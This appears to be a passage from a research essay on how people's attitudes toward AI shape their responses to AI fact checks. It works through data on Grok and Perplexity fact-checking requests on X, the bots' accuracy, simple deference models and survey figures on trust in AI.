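A message can change how people respond to an AI system while barely changing their wider views of AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning cut persuasion by more than a quarter but lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI rated their trust in healthcare AI at 6.2 out of 9 with the warning and 6.3 without it. These experiments show that beliefs about a source can affect how people respond to it, but not that a general liking for AI has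 the same effect.

Experiments that assign expectations could overestimate or underestimate the effect of attitudes. They could overestimate it because the message is fresh in participants' minds, and participants may guess that the researchers want it to influence their answers, especially when they are rating the chatbot. They could underestimate it because a single message is easy to discard. More than half of the people who were told that the mental health chatbot was manipulative disagreed after talking with it, whereas someone who has distrusted AI for years might treat one pleasant conversation as an exception.

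A rough calculation suggests how much an attitude might matter if it worked only through expected accuracy. In Amaddio and colleagues' first study, each additional point of trust in AI went with an accuracy estimate about 6.1 percentage points higher. In their second, describing the system as 97% instead of 67% accurate lowered belief in the false claim by 0.51 points, on a scale from −3 to 3. If belief changes in proportion to expected accuracy, one point of trust should lower it by

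0.51 × 6.1 / 30 ≈ 0.10 points.

The true figure could be higher, because many participants probably doubted the 97% claim and changed their expectations by less than 30 points. If their expectations changed by only 15 points, each point of trust would change belief by about 0.2 points. Amaddio and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of either size among the 302 people in their first study.

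## AI fact checks on social media and who is harmed by errors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided who saw an AI's verdict and on which claims, but on X users make those choices. Anyone can reply to a post, tag xAI's chatbot Grok or a similar account run by the AI search company Perplexity, and ask whether the post is true. The answer appears publicly beneath the question. Studies of these exchanges don't measure users' attitudes toward AI, so estimating who is likely to be harmed by errors requires combining their results with survey data and doing some arithmetic.

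### Who asks for fact checks

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites the latest count by Renault and colleagues, who found 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. An earlier version of that work, *@Grok Is This True?*, found that such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a share of 17.8%, and *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found 21.7%. The teams probably defined a fact-checking request differently.

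People who ask Grok for fact checks lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic, but people in both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Republicans who use Grok are therefore likely to see many verdicts on posts from their own side, including some unwelcome ones.

Some users ask questions without wanting to know the answer. Mei and colleagues found that users sought support for their own argument in 18.9% of exchanges and debated Grok in 13.5%. Wack and Warren classed 24.4% of verification requests as rhetorical or containing no real question.

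Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users in their sample of 169,137 exchanges asked Grok something only once. This probably overstates how many people try it once and stop, because the sample is a small share of all exchanges and would miss most of a regular user's other requests.

### How often the verdicts are right

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in the earlier version, which used 100 posts. There, the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, while Grok's replies on X agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. A 1.4-point difference on 188 posts is too small to establish whether Grok-3 was as good as a professional or somewhat worse.

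Agreement of 58% also doesn't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time, since the professionals often contradicted each other. Suppose that there are only two possible verdicts and that everyone's errors are independent. Fact-checkers who are each right 71.6% of the time would then agree with one another on

0.716² + 0.284² = 59.3%

of posts, and an AI that agreed with them 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the actual ratings allowed for partial disagreement. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, but one called a post true and the other called it false in only 13.6% of cases.

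Wack and Warren collected a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. The researchers had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right whenever the two disagreed, about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts rejected an accurate post. DeVerna and colleagues found that such errors substantially reduced belief in true headlines.

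Two chatbots can also make the same mistake. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, both bots wrongly confirmed a rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran (Al-Monitor, 2025). DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok's verdicts on the conflict were often inaccurate or inconsistent. Indicator, a publication on online deception, suggests that Grok may be right more often than not overall, but advises against relying on it for fast-moving news or images of conflict.

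Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, so a reader who doubts one of these answers usually has to start her own search.

### How readers respond, and how many there are

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. When the researchers named the bot, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. This fits the idea that opinions of a particular system can matter more than attitudes toward AI in general. Grok belongs to Elon Musk, a prominent political figure, while many people may not associate Perplexity with politics.

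Few people on X see any one reply from Grok. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views per reply. In the later sample by Mei and colleagues, half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Most of Grok's replies appear partway down a thread, hours after the original post.

The total audience can still be large, because a few replies reach many people. Replies in the later sample averaged 147 views, and Grok answered about 62% of requests. If those figures held for all 1,555,275 fact-checking requests, the answers would have had about 140 million views. That total includes repeat views by the same person, and people who saw an answer didn't necessarily believe it. The person most at risk from a typical wrong verdict, though, is the one who asked for the fact check.

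### When deference helps

Suppose Ana judges a share *h* of claims correctly on her own, and the AI judges a share *a* correctly. She adopts the AI's answer on a share *w* of claims and keeps her own on the rest. Then

accuracy = (1 − w)h + wa = h + w(a − h)

More deference helps her only if the AI is right more often than she is (*a* > *h*). The table assumes she gets 60% right on her own.

| | Defers on 20% of claims | Defers on 40% of claims |
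|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time | 66% | 72% |
| AI right 50% of the time | 58% | 56% |

The formula assumes that Ana always receives a verdict of true or false, but Grok gave a mixed verdict or declined to judge on 22% of the posts it answered. The formula also assumes that the claims on which she defers are no harder than the others, for her or for the AI. Finally, it counts all mistakes as equally bad, although believing in a false cancer cure can do far more harm than doubting a football score.

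The most important assumption is that people don't defer selectively, following correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. If they do, even an AI less accurate than they are can help them. Suppose the AI is right half the time, and Ana follows 40% of its correct verdicts but only 20% of its wrong ones. If its errors are unrelated to hers, she gains on claims where it is right and she would have been wrong, and loses on claims where the reverse is true:

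gain = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 points

loss = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6 points

Her accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. Most of Grok's answers, however, lack the sources that would help a reader to be this selective.

The value of *h* also varies between readers. Grok rated about half of the posts that people questioned as accurate, so a reader who could only guess would be right about half the time. An AI that was right 68% of the time would help that reader, but it would harm a well-informed reader who could judge 80% of the posts correctly alone and deferred to it at random.

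### Adopted errors and rejected corrections

A reader can respond wrongly to an AI fact check by abandoning a correct belief because the AI contradicts it, or by keeping a false belief despite a sound correction. Suppose Ana, who likes AI, defers to it on 40% of claims, and Ben, who distrusts it, defers on 20%. Each would judge 60% of claims correctly alone, and neither defers selectively. The table shows the results over 100 claims, assuming the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs.

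| | Ana, AI right 90% | Ben, AI right 90% | Ana, AI right 50% | Ben, AI right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's error | 2.4 | 1.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Rejected a sound correction | 21.6 | 28.8 | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong, as was the AI | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Right | 72 | 66 | 56 | 58 |

Ana accepts twice as many of the AI's errors as Ben does, however accurate the AI is. When the AI is accurate, she accepts few errors, and Ben is harmed more because his distrust leads him to miss 7.2 more corrections than she does. With an inaccurate AI, Ana's extra errors outweigh the extra corrections she accepts.

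When Ana believes an AI error, she is worse off than if she had never seen the verdict, whereas Ben is no worse off than before if he rejects a sound correction. A platform might reasonably treat misleading Ana as the more serious failure, even if Ben's missed corrections are more common.

The difference in deference here is also larger than most of the evidence supports. If liking AI raised deference by 5 points instead of 20, Ana's advantage with the accurate AI would shrink from 6 points to 1.5.

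People may reject corrections more often as chatbots become politically contentious. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* notes that prominent figures increasingly portray the models as partisan. In its experiment, the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. If such political attacks reduced Ana's deference by the same proportion, she would defer on about 29% of claims instead of 40%, and her accuracy with the better AI would fall from 72% to about 69%. Mei and colleagues describe similar accusations against Grok. Some users called it a tool of the left or the mainstream media, often after it had rejected a conspiracy theory, and others said it served Musk.

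### How common each attitude is

Americans are more wary of AI than enthusiastic about it. In a February survey of 5,119 adults reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% expected it to be positive, and 31% expected it to be equally positive and negative. A June survey in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

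AI enthusiasts may account for few of the errors that people adopt, even if they defer to AI fact checks more often. Suppose the excited group defers on 40% of claims, the mixed group on 30% and the concerned group on 20%, and that all three see the same verdicts and are equally accurate without them. The excited group would then account for about 14% of adopted errors and the concerned group for about 41%, because the concerned group is much larger. A platform that tried to protect only AI enthusiasts would miss most of the harm.

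Concern about AI doesn't keep people from using it. In the February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of adults 50 and over. Yet adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Overall, 49% of adults used chatbots, 13% used them for news, and 8% used Grok.

More people say they would rely on AI when asked whether they trust its information. In August 2026, the research company Public First surveyed over 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 in England for a report by Anthony Seldon and Tim Bunting. Nearly half trusted AI over a human to check a fact, according to Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking*, and the share was higher among young men. But AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) describes a YouGov poll in which only 6% of young people in England who talked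 to chatbots trusted them more than a real person. The different questions probably explain most of the gap, since a teenager can think a chatbot knows more facts than her friends do and still trust her friends more.

This kind of trust often coexists with caution. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026) surveyed 2,018 people aged 8 to 17. According to Nominet's *Awareness, Transparency, and Trust*, 31% of them said they believed everything AI told them and 43% disagreed, while 54% said they often checked whether it was correct. Among adults, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that half of those who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them, and that many said they verified answers about health or politics. In a survey by DSIT, the UK government's technology department, 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate.

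These answers are more relevant to fact checks than general concern is, but they don't measure how much people defer to AI, and people who say they check may not.

### How a zero average can hide harm

When people differ in what they know, AI fact checks can make one group less accurate even if their average effect is zero. An average of zero would hide little if everyone were equally accurate alone and saw equally accurate verdicts, because deferring to right and wrong verdicts alike would then move everyone's accuracy in the same direction.

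Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. Without it, Ana, who follows the news, judges 80% of claims correctly, and Ben judges 50% correctly. As before, she defers to the AI on 40% of claims and he defers on 20%.

| | Alone | With the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| Ben | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

An experiment with equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben would find no average effect, even though the AI made people like Ana worse off. Nobody has shown that readers on X divide this way, but it is plausible that some well-informed people also view AI favourably, since university graduates held more favourable views of it in the Australian survey.

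Harm can also be concentrated on particular claims. If an AI wrongly rejects a few true posts, it harms the people who needed the accurate information and whoever published it, even if average discernment doesn't change. If supporters of one party mostly choose a less accurate bot, as in the experiment with politically designed chatbots, an average across all users won't show their extra errors.

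### People who seek out a verdict

Experiments that assign fact checks estimate their effect on people who might never have asked for them. On X, the main audience is people who chose which post to check, which bot to ask and when. People who ask for fact checks can differ greatly from those who don't, as DeVerna and colleagues found in the condition where fact checks were optional.

People on X choose whether to ask for a fact check, so the effect there could be larger or smaller than in an experiment. Someone who sincerely asks whether a post is true is probably unsure, so she has more to gain from a correct verdict and less reason to resist a wrong one. Someone who tags Grok to win an argument has already made up his mind, and may repeat the answer when it supports him and attack it when it doesn't. This is also selective deference, but it does little to protect him from errors because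 he selects verdicts by whether he likes them.

*@grokSet* (2026), which presents a collection of over a million posts involving Grok, points out that people on social media manage their image in front of an audience, which gives them reasons to argue for show that they wouldn't have in a private chat. Participants who answer anonymously in a laboratory don't have that audience either.

People who distrust AI presumably ask for fewer AI fact checks, so they see fewer errors but are also less likely to receive a correction. They would see far more AI verdicts if a platform displayed one under every disputed post. The experiments that assigned fact checks to participants would be a better guide to that design than to the current one, in which users have to ask.

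### The case for deployment

The best argument for AI fact checks is that most posts would otherwise get no fact check. On X, users can also write short corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify. Only 968, or 3.3%, ever displayed a note, while Grok answered 30,390 requests about the same posts. Bobek and colleagues found that more than half of all prompts to Grok were in languages other than English, and professional fact-checkers could hardly cover them all.

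Grok is also much faster than Community Notes. Its median response time was 2.68 minutes in the spring of 2025 and 59 seconds in early 2026, while the first helpful Community Note appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post. But users waited a median of about six hours before asking Grok to verify a post, so in practice its answer came about 15 hours before the note.

AI fact checks can also confirm true posts, which other systems rarely do. Community Notes never displays notes saying that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and X showed none. Only 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts in a large database were "true". Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate story may therefore have nowhere else to confirm it quickly.

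AI fact checks can therefore be worth using even if they are less reliable than a professional's. By the rule above, they have to be more reliable than the reader's own judgement, or she has to be good at spotting their errors. The experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that the bots' verdicts improve accuracy on average.

AI fact checks could reduce human fact-checking, which would offset some of this benefit. Indicator reports a study by Zhou and Hou in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings on Community Notes all fell below their expected levels in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Zhou and Hou projected those levels from only the three months before the launch, so something else could have caused the fall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were no less likely to receive a helpful note, but comparing posts would miss a decline in note-writing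 across the whole platform.

Fast fact checks are also most useful in the first hours of a story, when a chatbot can find little reliable reporting. Readers know little then too, so an AI might still be more accurate than their guesses. But as the rumour about Chinese cargo planes shows, both bots can confirm a falsehood at that stage, before readers can easily check it.
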